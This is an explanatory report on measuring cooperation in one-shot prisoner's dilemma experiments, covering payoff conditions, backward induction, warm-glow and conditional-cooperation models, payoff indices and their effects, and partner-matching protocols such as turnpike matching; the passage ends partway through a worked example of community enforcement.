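# Measuring cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with random partners and alternating roles

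## The prisoner's dilemma and why defection dominates

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The name comes from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker, in which a prosecutor tempts two accomplices in separate cells to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. John Nash, who commented on a draft of their report, pointed out that playing a hundred rounds against the same opponent does not settle what is rational in a single round.

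An experimenter can collect many single decisions from each player by assigning a new partner for every game. Each game is then one-shot, meaning that the two players play it once and do not expect to meet again. A player's individual cooperation rate is the share of their games in which they cooperated.

### Payoffs and dominance

The row player picks a row of the payoff table, and the column player picks a column. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

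| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | R, R | S, T |
| **Row player defects** | T, S | P, P |

T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

A player does better by defecting, whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates, the player gets T by defecting and R by cooperating, and T is larger. If the partner defects, the player gets P by defecting and S by cooperating, and P is larger. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. The same comparisons hold for the column player, so defection is dominant for both. To work this out, each player needs to know only his or her own payoffs and does not have to guess how clever or selfish the partner is.

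An equilibrium is an outcome from which neither player could gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain T − R by switching to defection. An outcome with one cooperator and one defector is not an equilibrium either, because the cooperator could gain P − S by switching. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since a player who switched to cooperation would lose P − S. Each player gets P in this equilibrium, but would get R if both cooperated.

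Many experimenters add a second condition, 2R > T + S, which means that two cooperators earn more between them than a cooperator and a defector do. When the same two people play repeatedly, they therefore earn more by both cooperating every round than by alternating who defects and who cooperates. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, take the condition from Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah (1965).

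Players who change partners after every game cannot take turns in this way, but the condition still matters for interpreting a cooperation rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that without it, players can do better than universal cooperation even by choosing independently at random. For example, T = 1000, R = 400, P = 350 and S = 0 satisfy the first condition but not the second. If everyone always cooperates, everyone earns 400. If everyone cooperates with probability 0.6, the average payoff is 0.36 × 400 + 0.24 × 1000 + 0.24 × 0 + 0.16 × 350 = 440. The less cooperative group earns more, so a high cooperation rate no longer indicates a good outcome.

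Ties between payoffs weaken the dominance argument. If P = S, defecting is only weakly dominant, because it gives a higher payoff than cooperating against a cooperator but the same payoff against a defector. An outcome where one player cooperates and the other defects is then also an equilibrium, since the cooperator gains nothing by switching and the defector would lose T − R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly says that mutual defection remains the only equilibrium in such a game. The tie also makes cooperation harder to interpret, because a player who is sure that the partner will defect loses nothing by cooperating and may do so for no particular reason.

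### An experiment with 40 players

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, had 40 students at the University of Iowa play the following version.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 800, 800 | 0, 1000 |
| **Row player defects** | 1000, 0 | 350, 350 |

Both conditions hold because 1000 > 800 > 350 > 0 and 1600 > 1000. Each student played 20 one-shot games, each with a new anonymous partner, in an order that prevented any choice from influencing a later partner. The students switched between the row and column roles after each game.

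The points in the table determined each player's chance of winning a dollar. After every game, one player drew a ticket from a box of tickets numbered 1 to 1000, and everyone whose points equalled or exceeded that number won $1. Mutual cooperation therefore gave each player an 80% chance of winning, mutual defection gave each a 35% chance, and a player who defected on a cooperator was certain to win.

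The lottery is meant to keep players' attitudes to risk from affecting their choices. Each game pays either a dollar or nothing, so cautious players and gamblers should both want the highest possible chance of the dollar, which means the highest expected number of points. Defection would dominate even without the lottery, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S for anyone who prefers more money to less. But without it, attitudes to risk could affect the choice once a player weighs how likely the partner is to cooperate or defect.

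### Why a known number of rounds changes nothing

The students knew that there would be 20 games. Under the standard assumptions, a selfish player, one who cares only about his or her own payoffs, still has no reason to cooperate early on to build up goodwill. The argument is easiest to follow for two selfish players who know they will face each other for ten rounds.

Round 10 is the last, so it is an ordinary one-shot game and both players defect, whatever happened earlier. In round 9, both players can work out that round 10 will end in mutual defection and add 350 points to each total, regardless of what they do now. Cooperating in round 9 therefore earns no later reward and defecting brings no later punishment, so only that round's payoffs matter. Both players defect because T is greater than R and P is greater than S. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round 8 and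 each earlier round back to round 1. Each player finishes with 3,500 points, when steady cooperation would have earned them 8,000 each.

The argument also holds when partners change. In the last of 20 games with different people, every selfish player defects regardless of what he or she has seen. No choice in game 19 can change that, so they all defect in game 19 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier game. The players do not need to know the exact number of rounds, as long as they share the knowledge of some upper limit.

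Backward induction, however, requires stronger assumptions than the dominance proof. Each player must be certain that the other is selfish, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. In 1982 the economist David Kreps and three co-authors showed that the conclusion can fail if players have a little doubt.

In a two-round game with the Iowa payoffs, a selfish player can gain by cooperating first if the partner might be playing tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move). Suppose the player believes that the partner follows tit for tat with probability r, and is otherwise selfish but will cooperate in round 1 and defect in round 2. Cooperating first and defecting second earns the player 800 + 1000r + 350(1 − r). Defecting twice earns 1000 + 350. The first total is larger when 650r > 200, or r is above about 31%. In longer games, a much smaller initial probability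 can be enough.

A selfish player may cooperate to build a reputation, and the main reason to change partners is to remove this motive. If players meet a new partner every time and their choices cannot influence later partners, they have no reputation to build. The theory of Kreps and his co-authors then predicts that selfish players will not cooperate.

Besides the one-shot games, Cooper and colleagues had 30 other players complete two series of ten rounds, each series with a single partner. Those players cooperated in 52% of choices in the first series and 57% in the second, so backward induction described their behavior badly. The reputation theory did little better. Only 3 of the 30 pairs behaved consistently with it, and players cooperated in 14 of the 60 final-round choices, when a reputation could no longer help them. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely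 Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, pooled earlier experiments of this kind and ran a new one. They found that the parameters of the repeated game significantly affect how much people cooperate at the start, where backward induction predicts defection whatever the parameters are.

Players cooperated less in the one-shot games, but they still cooperated in 22% of their choices over the last ten games. This cooperation is harder to explain if players are selfish, because they had no shared future and could not build a reputation.

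### Why people may still cooperate

The dominance proof is valid for players who want as much as possible of what the table lists, which in an experiment is money or chances of money. Gächter and colleagues call the entries material payoffs and make no claim about how they relate to utility, the economist's term for everything a person values in an outcome. Someone who dislikes ending up with more than the other person, or who thinks cooperating is right, may know the material payoffs and still be playing a different game, because they also value other things.

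Cooper and colleagues model this by adding one quantity, w. A player who cooperates gets satisfaction worth w points in addition to the points from the game, whatever the partner does. Economists call this satisfaction a warm glow. A player with w = 250 values the act of cooperating as much as an additional 25% chance of winning the dollar.

Let q be the player's belief that the partner will cooperate, expressed as a probability. The two choices are then worth, on average:

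- cooperating: 800q + 0(1 − q) + w
- defecting: 1000q + 350(1 − q)

The player cooperates if the first is larger, and rearranging gives

w > 200q + 350(1 − q).

The right-hand side is the number of points a player expects to lose by cooperating. The player gives up T − R = 200 points against a cooperator and P − S = 350 against a defector, so the expected loss falls from 350 to 200 as q, the player's confidence that the partner will cooperate, rises from 0 to 1. Solving for q gives the confidence a player needs in order to cooperate, q > (350 − w)/150.

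| Satisfaction w | Choice |
|---|---|
| 150 | defects whatever q is |
| 250 | cooperates if q > 2/3 |
| 300 | cooperates if q > 1/3 |
| 400 | cooperates whatever q is |

For a player with w below 200, defection remains dominant, and Cooper and colleagues call such players egoists. For a player with w above 350, cooperation is dominant. A player with w between 200 and 350 is a conditional cooperator, who cooperates if sufficiently confident that the partner will too. Someone who expected a random partner to cooperate 22% of the time, the rate in the experiment's last ten games, would need a w of about 317, near the top of this range, to cooperate.

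Conditional cooperation makes the outcome depend on what people expect of one another. Suppose 80% of the players in a group have w = 250 and the other 20% are selfish. If the conditional cooperators all expect one another to cooperate, q is 0.8, which exceeds 2/3, so they cooperate. If they all expect one another to defect, q is 0, so they defect. Both expectations are self-fulfilling. There is also an unstable third equilibrium in which each conditional cooperator cooperates with probability 5/6, which makes q exactly 2/3 and leaves them indifferent. The same people with the same payoffs could therefore produce a cooperation rate of 80% or zero, and a player who never cooperates could be selfish or just pessimistic about the others.

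Experimenters can separate motives from expectations by letting one player move second. If the second mover states in advance how they will respond to cooperation and to defection, they don't have to guess what the first mover will do. Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and Quercia used this method in *Validating a survey measure of conditional cooperation* (2026), with 259 students in Verona and payoffs of €19, €15, €6 and €0. Of these students, 78% were conditional cooperators, who responded to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection. Another 19% always defected, and only 2% always cooperated.

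That majority may not be exactly the same size in games where both players choose at once. In *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, Columbus and Böhm (2021) found that choices stated in advance for each possible move of the partner were more selfish than players' choices and beliefs in the simultaneous game would predict. The gap came entirely from conditional cooperators who expected little cooperation from others.

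The Verona results also point to a weakness in the model. With a fixed w, a second mover is a conditional cooperator only if w is larger than T − R and smaller than P − S. In the Verona game, that means a satisfaction worth between €4 and €6, and it is hard to believe that 78% of the students fell within such a narrow range. The same students had earlier answered questions about an unpaid version of the game with payoffs of €35, €25, €10 and €0. Both gaps in that version are €10, so no value of w meets the two conditions, yet more than 80% answered as conditional cooperators.

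Results from Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, support the same conclusion. They had people play eight versions of the game with systematically varied payoffs. In three of the eight, T − R was larger than P − S, so a fixed w could not have produced any conditional cooperators. The share of conditional cooperators was at least 27% in every version and reached 48% in the most favourable one.

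The natural fix is to let the satisfaction depend on the partner, so that cooperating feels better when the partner also cooperates. Suppose it is worth 400 points if the partner cooperates and nothing if the partner defects. In the Iowa game such a player cooperates if 400q > 200q + 350(1 − q), which requires q to be above 7/11, or about 64%. This player is again a conditional cooperator, with a threshold close to that of the player whose w is a constant 250, so choices in the one-shot game alone would hardly distinguish the two.

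Random error could also produce some of these patterns, since a selfish player who makes occasional mistakes can look like a conditional cooperator. To check this, Baader and colleagues ran a second study with 64 games and estimated each second mover's error and preferences together. About two thirds of the second movers gave a significantly positive weight to the other player's payoff, which error alone would not explain. In the eight-game study, however, more than 70% of the players changed their strategy as second mover at least once. In a later version of the paper, Baader and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation arises from the interaction between a game's incentives and a person's preferences. Someone who is a conditional cooperator at one set of payoffs may be a consistent defector at another.

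## Choosing the payoffs, and how they shift cooperation

If every player followed the dominant choice, the size of the payoffs would not matter, because any four numbers in the right order would produce a cooperation rate of zero.

The payoffs affect how often real players cooperate. Gächter and colleagues had 62 students at the University of Nottingham play 15 one-shot games with different payoffs, and told them no results until they had finished. The share of students who cooperated ranged from 37% to 77%. Two of the games had the same T (£9.80), R (£5) and S (zero) but differed in P, the payoff for mutual defection. In those games, 37% of the students cooperated when P was £4.80 and 76% when it was 20p.

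The jump has two plausible explanations. Lowering P reduces P − S, the amount a cooperator loses if the partner defects, from £4.80 to 20p. It also increases R − P, the amount each player gains if both cooperate rather than both defect, from 20p to £4.80. In the warm-glow model, only the smaller loss would matter, because the expected cost of cooperating depends on T − R and P − S but not on R − P. Someone who cares about what the pair earns would also respond to R − P.

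Changing R causes a similar problem, since a higher R reduces the temptation T − R and increases the gain R − P. Only T and S each affect a single gap. Much of the research on payoffs aims to separate the effects of these three gaps.

### Six indices of the payoffs

Researchers turn the gaps into ratios to compare games that pay in different units, such as points and pounds. The best-known ratio is K, which Anatol Rapoport proposed in 1967. It divides the gain from mutual cooperation by the range of payoffs, T − S. K lies between 0 and 1, and a higher K means a milder conflict between private and joint interests.

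Two more indices come from rescaling the payoff table. If we subtract P from every payoff and divide the result by R − P, mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation is worth 1. A player who defects on a cooperator then gets 1 + g, where g is the normalized gain. A player who cooperates with a defector gets −l, where l is the normalized loss.

In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) instead divided each gap by the larger of its two payoffs to get the indices TEMPT, RISK and EFF (for efficiency). Here are all six indices for the Iowa game, which has payoffs of 1000, 800, 350 and 0.

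| Index | Formula | Iowa game | After adding 200 to every payoff | After doubling every payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | (R − P)/(T − S) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| g | (T − R)/(R − P) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| l | (P − S)/(R − P) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| TEMPT | (T − R)/T | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| RISK | (P − S)/P | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| EFF | (R − P)/R | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Doubling the payoffs changes none of the indices, because the factor of two cancels. Adding 200 to every payoff leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so K, g and l stay the same, but TEMPT, RISK and EFF all fall because each divides a gap by a payoff that is now larger. A show-up fee has the same effect as adding a constant if players count it as part of their earnings. K, g and l are therefore safer for comparing experiments with different fees.

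Another weakness of RISK is that it equals 1 whenever S is zero, whatever P is. It is 1 in both £9.80 games, although a cooperator who meets a defector loses £4.80 in one and 20p in the other. The normalized loss l is 24 in the first and about 0.04 in the second. A researcher who uses RISK would say that risk was constant across these games, even though l fell enormously.

K is a function of g and l. The range T − S is the sum of the three gaps, so dividing through by R − P gives

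K = 1/(1 + g + l).

For the Iowa game, K is 1/(1 + 0.44 + 0.78) = 0.45. K stays the same when one of g and l rises by as much as the other falls. For example, a game with payoffs of 1000, 950, 500 and 0 also has a K of 0.45. In that game, however, defecting on a cooperator gains only 50 points, compared with 200 in the Iowa game, and cooperating with a defector loses 500 rather than 350. Players can therefore have quite different reasons to defect in two games with the same K, and Gächter and colleagues cite several studies in which cooperation rates differed between such games.

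The condition 2R > T + S also has a simple form in these terms. It holds exactly when g < 1 + l.

### What happens when one payoff changes

In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had 348 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, make one choice each. T was $7, P was $2 and S was $1, while the payoff for mutual cooperation was $3, $4, $5 or $6, depending on the session.

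| R | Cooperation rate | K | g | l | TEMPT | RISK | EFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 23% | 0.17 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| $4 | 34% | 0.33 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $5 | 51% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| $6 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Each additional dollar for mutual cooperation raised the probability of cooperating by about 12 percentage points. No earlier game could have influenced the choice, and everyone received the payoff from the one game they played, so this is strong evidence that payoffs matter. It does not show why they matter, because five of the six indices move together. As R rises from $3 to $6, the temptation falls from $4 to $1 while the gain from mutual cooperation rises from $1 to $4.

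The two lower values of R also fail the condition 2R > T + S. With R at $3, two cooperators earn $6 together, but a cooperator and a defector earn $8. In that game, a player who wanted the highest total would defect against a cooperator. Some of the difference between 23% and 60% may come from this change in which outcome earns the pair the most.

Engel and Zhurakhovska (2016) changed P instead. Their participants played 11 games with the same T, R and S, and cooperated less as P rose. As Gächter and colleagues point out, a higher P both increases risk and reduces the gain from cooperation, so either could explain the result.

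Ahn, Ostrom, Schmidt, Shupp and Walker published two experiments in 2001 that come closer to separating the motives. They measured greed as (T − R)/(T − S) and fear as (P − S)/(T − S). Greed, fear and K add up to 1, so greed cannot rise unless fear or K falls.

Schmidt and colleagues varied R and P across six games and kept T and S fixed. Greed and fear had effects of similar size. But with T and S fixed, increasing greed requires lowering R, and increasing fear requires raising P. Either change reduces the gain from mutual cooperation by as much as it increases greed or fear.

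Ahn and colleagues kept R and P fixed and combined high and low values of T with high and low values of S, so the gain R − P was the same in all four games. Greed reduced cooperation more than fear did. This is the cleaner of the two comparisons, but it does not test the effect of a larger gain. In both experiments, players saw the result of each game before playing the next, and their earlier results affected their choices.

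### Eight games that vary three indices separately

Gächter and colleagues designed their main experiments to avoid both problems. They chose a low and a high value for each of TEMPT, RISK and EFF and built a game for each of the eight combinations. R is always 500 tokens. T sets the level of TEMPT and P sets the level of EFF. They then chose S to make RISK 0.55 or 0.90. All the games satisfy both payoff conditions.

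For the first study, the experimenters recruited 162 Nottingham students and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play all eight games. Three students and 39 workers dropped out during the experiment. Participants had to correctly answer eight questions about each payoff table before choosing. They learned nothing about other players' choices until the end, when the experimenters paid each pair for one game drawn at random. In the second study, 1,609 Mechanical Turk workers each played only one of the eight games, with about 200 people per game.

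| T | R | P | S | TEMPT | RISK | EFF | K | Students, all eight games | Workers, all eight games | Workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 500 | 200 | 90 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 600 | 500 | 200 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 800 | 500 | 200 | 90 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 800 | 500 | 200 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
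| 600 | 500 | 400 | 180 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| 600 | 500 | 400 | 40 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 800 | 500 | 400 | 180 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| 800 | 500 | 400 | 40 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

They then estimated the effect of each index with regressions that hold the other two constant and adjust for characteristics such as age and gender. These are the changes in the cooperation rate, in percentage points, when an index rises by 0.1. An asterisk marks effects statistically significant at the 5% level.

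| Index | Students, all eight games | Workers, all eight games | Workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | +2.45* | +1.45* | +1.79* |
| TEMPT | −4.08* | −5.06* | −0.32 |
| RISK | −0.94 | −0.73 | −0.12 |

EFF increased cooperation in all three groups, as it had in the preliminary experiment. TEMPT reduced cooperation only among people who played all eight games, and RISK had no significant effect anywhere. Over the ranges tested in the first study, the students' cooperation rate changed by about 10 percentage points for EFF and 9 for TEMPT. Temptation looks more powerful than efficiency per unit because TEMPT varied by only 0.21, while EFF varied by 0.40.

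The effect of EFF is less consistent in individual games than on average. Among workers who played one game each, reducing P from 400 to 200 raised cooperation by 14 points when T was 600. When T was 800, it raised cooperation by 3 points in one comparison and did not change it in the other. Workers who played all eight games showed much the same pattern. Only the students clearly cooperated more at both levels of T when the gain from cooperation was larger. A larger gain may therefore do little to raise cooperation among online workers when the temptation to defect is strong.

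The second study found no overall effect of temptation, but the direction of the differences varied with P. Raising T from 600 to 800 lowered cooperation by 2 and 11 points when P was 200, but raised it by 9 and 3 points when P was 400. None of the four differences is significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and there is no obvious reason why a stronger temptation should increase cooperation.

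Temptation (T) matters only to people who see several games. Gächter and colleagues suggest that the contrast between one table and the next draws attention to T. Someone who sees a single table has nothing to compare it with. Alternatively, people who see several tables may think the experimenter expects them to react to the changes.

Inattention may have played a part too. The experimenters called the options A and B and decided at random which one meant cooperation. In the second study, people cooperated 31 percentage points less when cooperation was option B, a much larger effect than any payoff had. The labels had no significant effect in the first study. Random labels do not favor one game over another, but if many people picked A without thinking, the payoffs could influence fewer people.

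The experiment by Charness and colleagues also makes it hard to conclude that temptation is unimportant to people who play once. Their participants each saw only one table, and the cooperation rate rose by 37 points as R went from $3 to $6. If EFF had the same effect as in the one-game study, its rise of 0.33 over that range would account for only about 6 of those points. The rest might come from the falling temptation, from the failure of the second payoff condition at low R, or from differences between students in a classroom and workers online.

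K predicts the average rates fairly well. Across the 24 rates in the table of eight games, an increase of 0.1 in K goes with a cooperation rate about 3 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 5.4). But K cannot predict the rate in a particular experiment. The Iowa game has a K of 0.45. The game in the table with the closest K, 0.42, produced cooperation rates of 36%, 47% and 59% in the three groups, while the Iowa students cooperated in only 22% of their last ten games.

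### Gain from cooperation or risk of exploitation?

The eight games hold RISK constant as a ratio, so when P doubles from 200 to 400, S and the loss from cooperating with a defector, P − S, double too. In the games where RISK is 0.55, this loss rises from 110 tokens to 220. The larger loss, rather than the smaller gain from mutual cooperation, could therefore explain the lower cooperation in the low-EFF games.

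Two of the games help separate these explanations. With payoffs of 600, 500, 200 and 20, the loss is 180 tokens and the gain is 300. With payoffs of 600, 500, 400 and 180, the loss is 220 tokens and the gain is 100. The losses are similar, but in the game with the larger gain, cooperation was 7 points higher among students and 10 and 17 points higher in the two groups of workers.

The preliminary experiment also suggests that the gain from mutual cooperation matters much more than the loss. Cutting S from £4.60 to zero, with the other payoffs fixed, increased the loss by £4.60. Cooperation fell from 65% to 55% in one set of games and rose from 53% to 60% in another, but neither difference is significant. Raising P by £4.60, in the games at the start of this section, also removed nearly all the gain, and cooperation fell from 76% to 37%. The comparison is rough because the experiment had only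 62 students.

Gächter and colleagues suggest that the effect of risk is weak because the loss P − S matters only if the partner defects, and people who expect their partner to defect mostly want to defect anyway.

Risk may still have an effect. The students' estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 7.5 points to a rise of 1 point when RISK goes from 0.55 to 0.90. For workers who played one game, the range is from a fall of 5 points to a rise of about 4. Effects of this size could matter to an experimenter comparing two groups.

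Mengel reached a different conclusion by combining 96 earlier studies with more than 3,500 participants. Risk best explained why cooperation differed between one-shot games, while temptation best explained the differences between finitely repeated games. The one-shot analysis covers 73 games, including those in which players repeatedly met new partners at random. Raising RISK from 0 to 1 lowered the predicted cooperation rate by 25.5 percentage points. Higher EFF increased cooperation, and TEMPT had almost no effect.

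Some of those games were not prisoner's dilemmas by this report's definition. In several, P equaled S, so defection was only weakly dominant. In two, S was greater than P, so cooperation was the better reply to a defector. Gächter and colleagues reran the same regression after removing games that failed one or both payoff conditions.

| Games included | Number of games | RISK | TEMPT | EFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
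| All | 73 | −0.255 (0.061) | 0.003 (0.080) | 0.291 (0.089) |
| T > R > P > S | 66 | −0.142 (0.074) | 0.050 (0.084) | 0.360 (0.096) |
| T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S | 36 | −0.045 (0.123) | −0.492 (0.305) | 0.301 (0.149) |
| T > R > P > S but not 2R > T + S | 30 | −0.178 (0.105) | −0.165 (0.179) | 0.443 (0.122) |

The numbers in parentheses are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate. Removing seven games with a RISK of zero or less almost halves the estimated effect of RISK. These games are at the bottom of the scale, so they can strongly influence the slope. In the 36 games that meet both conditions, the estimated effect is close to zero.

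However, this estimate is less precise, with a standard error twice as large as the original's and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.21. That interval includes Mengel's −0.255, so the re-analysis cannot rule out an effect as large as hers. It does show that her result depends on which games count as prisoner's dilemmas.

Gächter and colleagues suspect that risk matters mainly in games where a cooperator and a defector together earn at least as much as two cooperators. In such a game, raising S reduces what a cooperator loses by accepting an unequal outcome that is good for the pair. But the estimates for the 36 and 30 games, −0.045 and −0.178, are too uncertain to establish a difference. Comparisons between published experiments are also weakened by differences in instructions and procedures, which vary along with the payoffs. The eight-game experiments avoid this problem, so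 they are better evidence of how changing the payoffs affects cooperation.

The practical advice has changed with the analysis. Mengel recommended that policymakers reduce the risk of cooperating rather than the temptation to defect. In an early working paper, *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020), researchers at Nottingham concluded that temptation had the largest effect. When the *European Economic Review* published the full set of experiments in 2024, Gächter and colleagues emphasized the gain from mutual cooperation.

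### The size of the stakes

None of the six indices measures how much money is at stake. Multiplying every payoff by 100 leaves the indices unchanged, although players might take a choice worth $500 more seriously than one worth $5. An experimenter could test this directly by giving randomly chosen groups the same payoff table but different exchange rates between points and money.

Pradiptyo, Sasmitasiwi and Sahadewo (2011), in *Evidence of homo economicus?*, used unusually high stakes but had no low-stakes group for comparison. At Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia, 96 people played 16 games with varied payoffs and a new partner each time, then played another 16 with the options renamed. The highest possible payoff was 200,000 rupiah, about a fifth of the participants' average monthly income. Participants cooperated in 10% of choices in the first session and 8% in the second.

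The instructions may have encouraged defection, so the stakes may not be the only cause of these low rates. They included the sentence "If you choose the right strategy, you may earn Rp200,000." Mutual cooperation paid 100,000, and a player could get 200,000 only by defecting on a cooperator. The participants also saw the result of every game, so those who cooperated soon learned that their partners usually defected.

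Gächter and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that stakes make little difference. One used public goods games, in which people decide how much to contribute to a shared fund, and the other covered both public goods and trust games. These games involve motives similar to those in the prisoner's dilemma, but neither study included it.

Their two studies used different stakes as well. In the first, 100 tokens were worth $1 to the online workers, but each game had a one-in-eight chance of being paid. In the second, 250 tokens were worth $1 and the single game was always paid. A difference of 100 tokens was therefore worth 12.5 cents on average in the first study and 40 cents in the second. The workers in the second study had more money at stake in each choice, so low stakes are unlikely to explain why they didn't respond to temptation.

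Payoffs that push almost everyone toward the same choice make it hard to compare individuals. The Indonesian participants cooperated an average of about 1.5 times each in the first 16 games, which leaves little room to tell one person from another. A table with a modest temptation to defect and a large gain from mutual cooperation should produce more varied choices. Using the same table in every game also ensures that differences between players' cooperation rates don't come from differences in their payoffs.

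## Matching players with random partners

After choosing the payoffs, the experimenter has to decide who plays whom. Changing partners after every game is not enough to make each game one-shot, because a player may meet an earlier partner again, or meet someone who has since played that partner.

### Four ways to pair players

The simplest protocol is fixed pairs. The computer draws the pairs once, and each pair plays every round together.

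Under random matching, the computer pairs players at random before every round within a matching group, a set of players who meet only each other. Twenty-four people in a laboratory could form one matching group or six groups of four. In a group of n, each of the other n − 1 players is equally likely to be the next partner, so the chance of meeting the same person in the next round is 1/(n − 1). This probability is 1/3 in a group of four, 1/5 in a group of six and 1/19 in a group of 20.

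Even in a large group, many players will meet again before the experiment ends. Over ten rounds in a group of 20, a player has a 39% chance of meeting the first partner again (1 − (18/19)^9). If partners are anonymous, neither player will notice, but both may know that it could happen.

In a round robin, everyone plays everyone else once, so n players can play n − 1 rounds without any pair meeting twice. But a player's choice can still affect that player later by influencing what other players do. Here is a round robin for four players.

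| Round | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | A–B, C–D |
| 2 | A–C, B–D |
| 3 | A–D, B–C |

If player A defects against B in round 1, B may react by defecting against D in round 2, and D may then defect against A in round 3. A's first defection would then lower A's own payoff in round 3, even though A had never met D before.

Turnpike matching prevents a player's choices from affecting the partners they meet later. It takes its name from a 1980 model by the economist Robert Townsend, in which one line of travelers heads east along a turnpike and another heads west at the same speed. Each traveler keeps meeting new people coming the other way, and anyone affected by an earlier meeting is already behind them. Cooper and colleagues used a circular version in their Iowa experiment. They explained it to players with a small example, in which red players 1 to 4 meet blue players a to d.

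| Red player | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c | d |
| 2 | b | c | d | a |
| 3 | c | d | a | b |
| 4 | d | a | b | c |

Suppose player 1 defects against a in round 1. Player a then meets 4, 3 and 2, and any of them might react by treating later partners worse. Player 4, for example, goes on to meet b in round 3 and c in round 4, but player 1 has already played both of them. Player 1's last partner, d, meets 4, 3 and 2 before any of them has met a, so nothing that happened in round 1 can influence d. The same holds for every other player and round. (Cooper and colleagues also printed the schedule from the blue players' side, but that table does not match this one. It has a meeting 2 in round 2, when 2 is playing c. Anyone copying the design should start from the red table.)

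The drawback is that a turnpike needs many players. Each red player can meet each blue player only once, so n players can play at most n/2 rounds. The 20 games in Iowa required 40 people.

| Protocol | Chance of the same partner next round | Can a choice influence a later partner? | Maximum rounds with n players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | 1 | Yes, directly | No limit |
| Random matching | 1/(n − 1) | Yes, directly or through others | No limit |
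| Round robin | 0 | Yes, through others | n − 1 |
| Turnpike | 0 | No | n/2 |

Turnpike players still learn from the partners they have had, and one player's defection can still make others in the session less cooperative. The rotation only prevents a player's choice from affecting that player's own later partners. It removes the motive to influence those partners only if players understand how it works. Ghidoni, Cleave and Suetens (2018), in *Perfect and Imperfect Strangers in Social Dilemmas*, told their turnpike players that a decision in one round could not affect the decisions of anyone they met later, and had them pass a short quiz before starting.

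### How a defection can return to the defector

Game theorists have worked out when the risk that a defection will spread back to the person who started it is enough to make selfish people cooperate. Michihiro Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only what happened in their own games. In the equilibrium he studied, players cooperate until a partner defects, and then defect against everyone. One defection therefore creates a second defector, the two may create two more, and eventually the whole group defects, including against the person who defected first.

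The theory needs a game without a known last round. Experimenters create one by randomly deciding after each round whether to continue. The series of rounds is called a supergame, and the chance of another round is the continuation probability. If it is 0.9, an average of ten rounds remain, including the current one.

Suppose a group of four plays with T = 30, R = 20, P = 10, S = 0 and a continuation probability of 0.9. Duffy and Ochs (2008) used these values with larger groups in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*. If everyone follows Kandori's rule, a player who always cooperates expects to earn 20 points a round for ten rounds, or 200 points.

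A player who defects instead gets 30 points in the first round and turns the partner into a defector. If there is another round, it has two possible outcomes.

- With probability 1/3, the two defectors meet each other and get 10 points each. The other two players are still cooperating.
- With probability 2/3, each defector meets a cooperator and gets 30 points. All four players defect from then on, and 10 points a round for an expected ten rounds is worth 100.

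Let D be the number of points a defector expects from this round onward when two of the four players are defecting. Then

D = 1/3 × (10 + 0.9D) + 2/3 × (30 + 0.9 × 100),

which gives D ≈ 119. The first defector therefore expects 30 + 0.9 × 119, or about 137 points, compared with 200 for cooperating.

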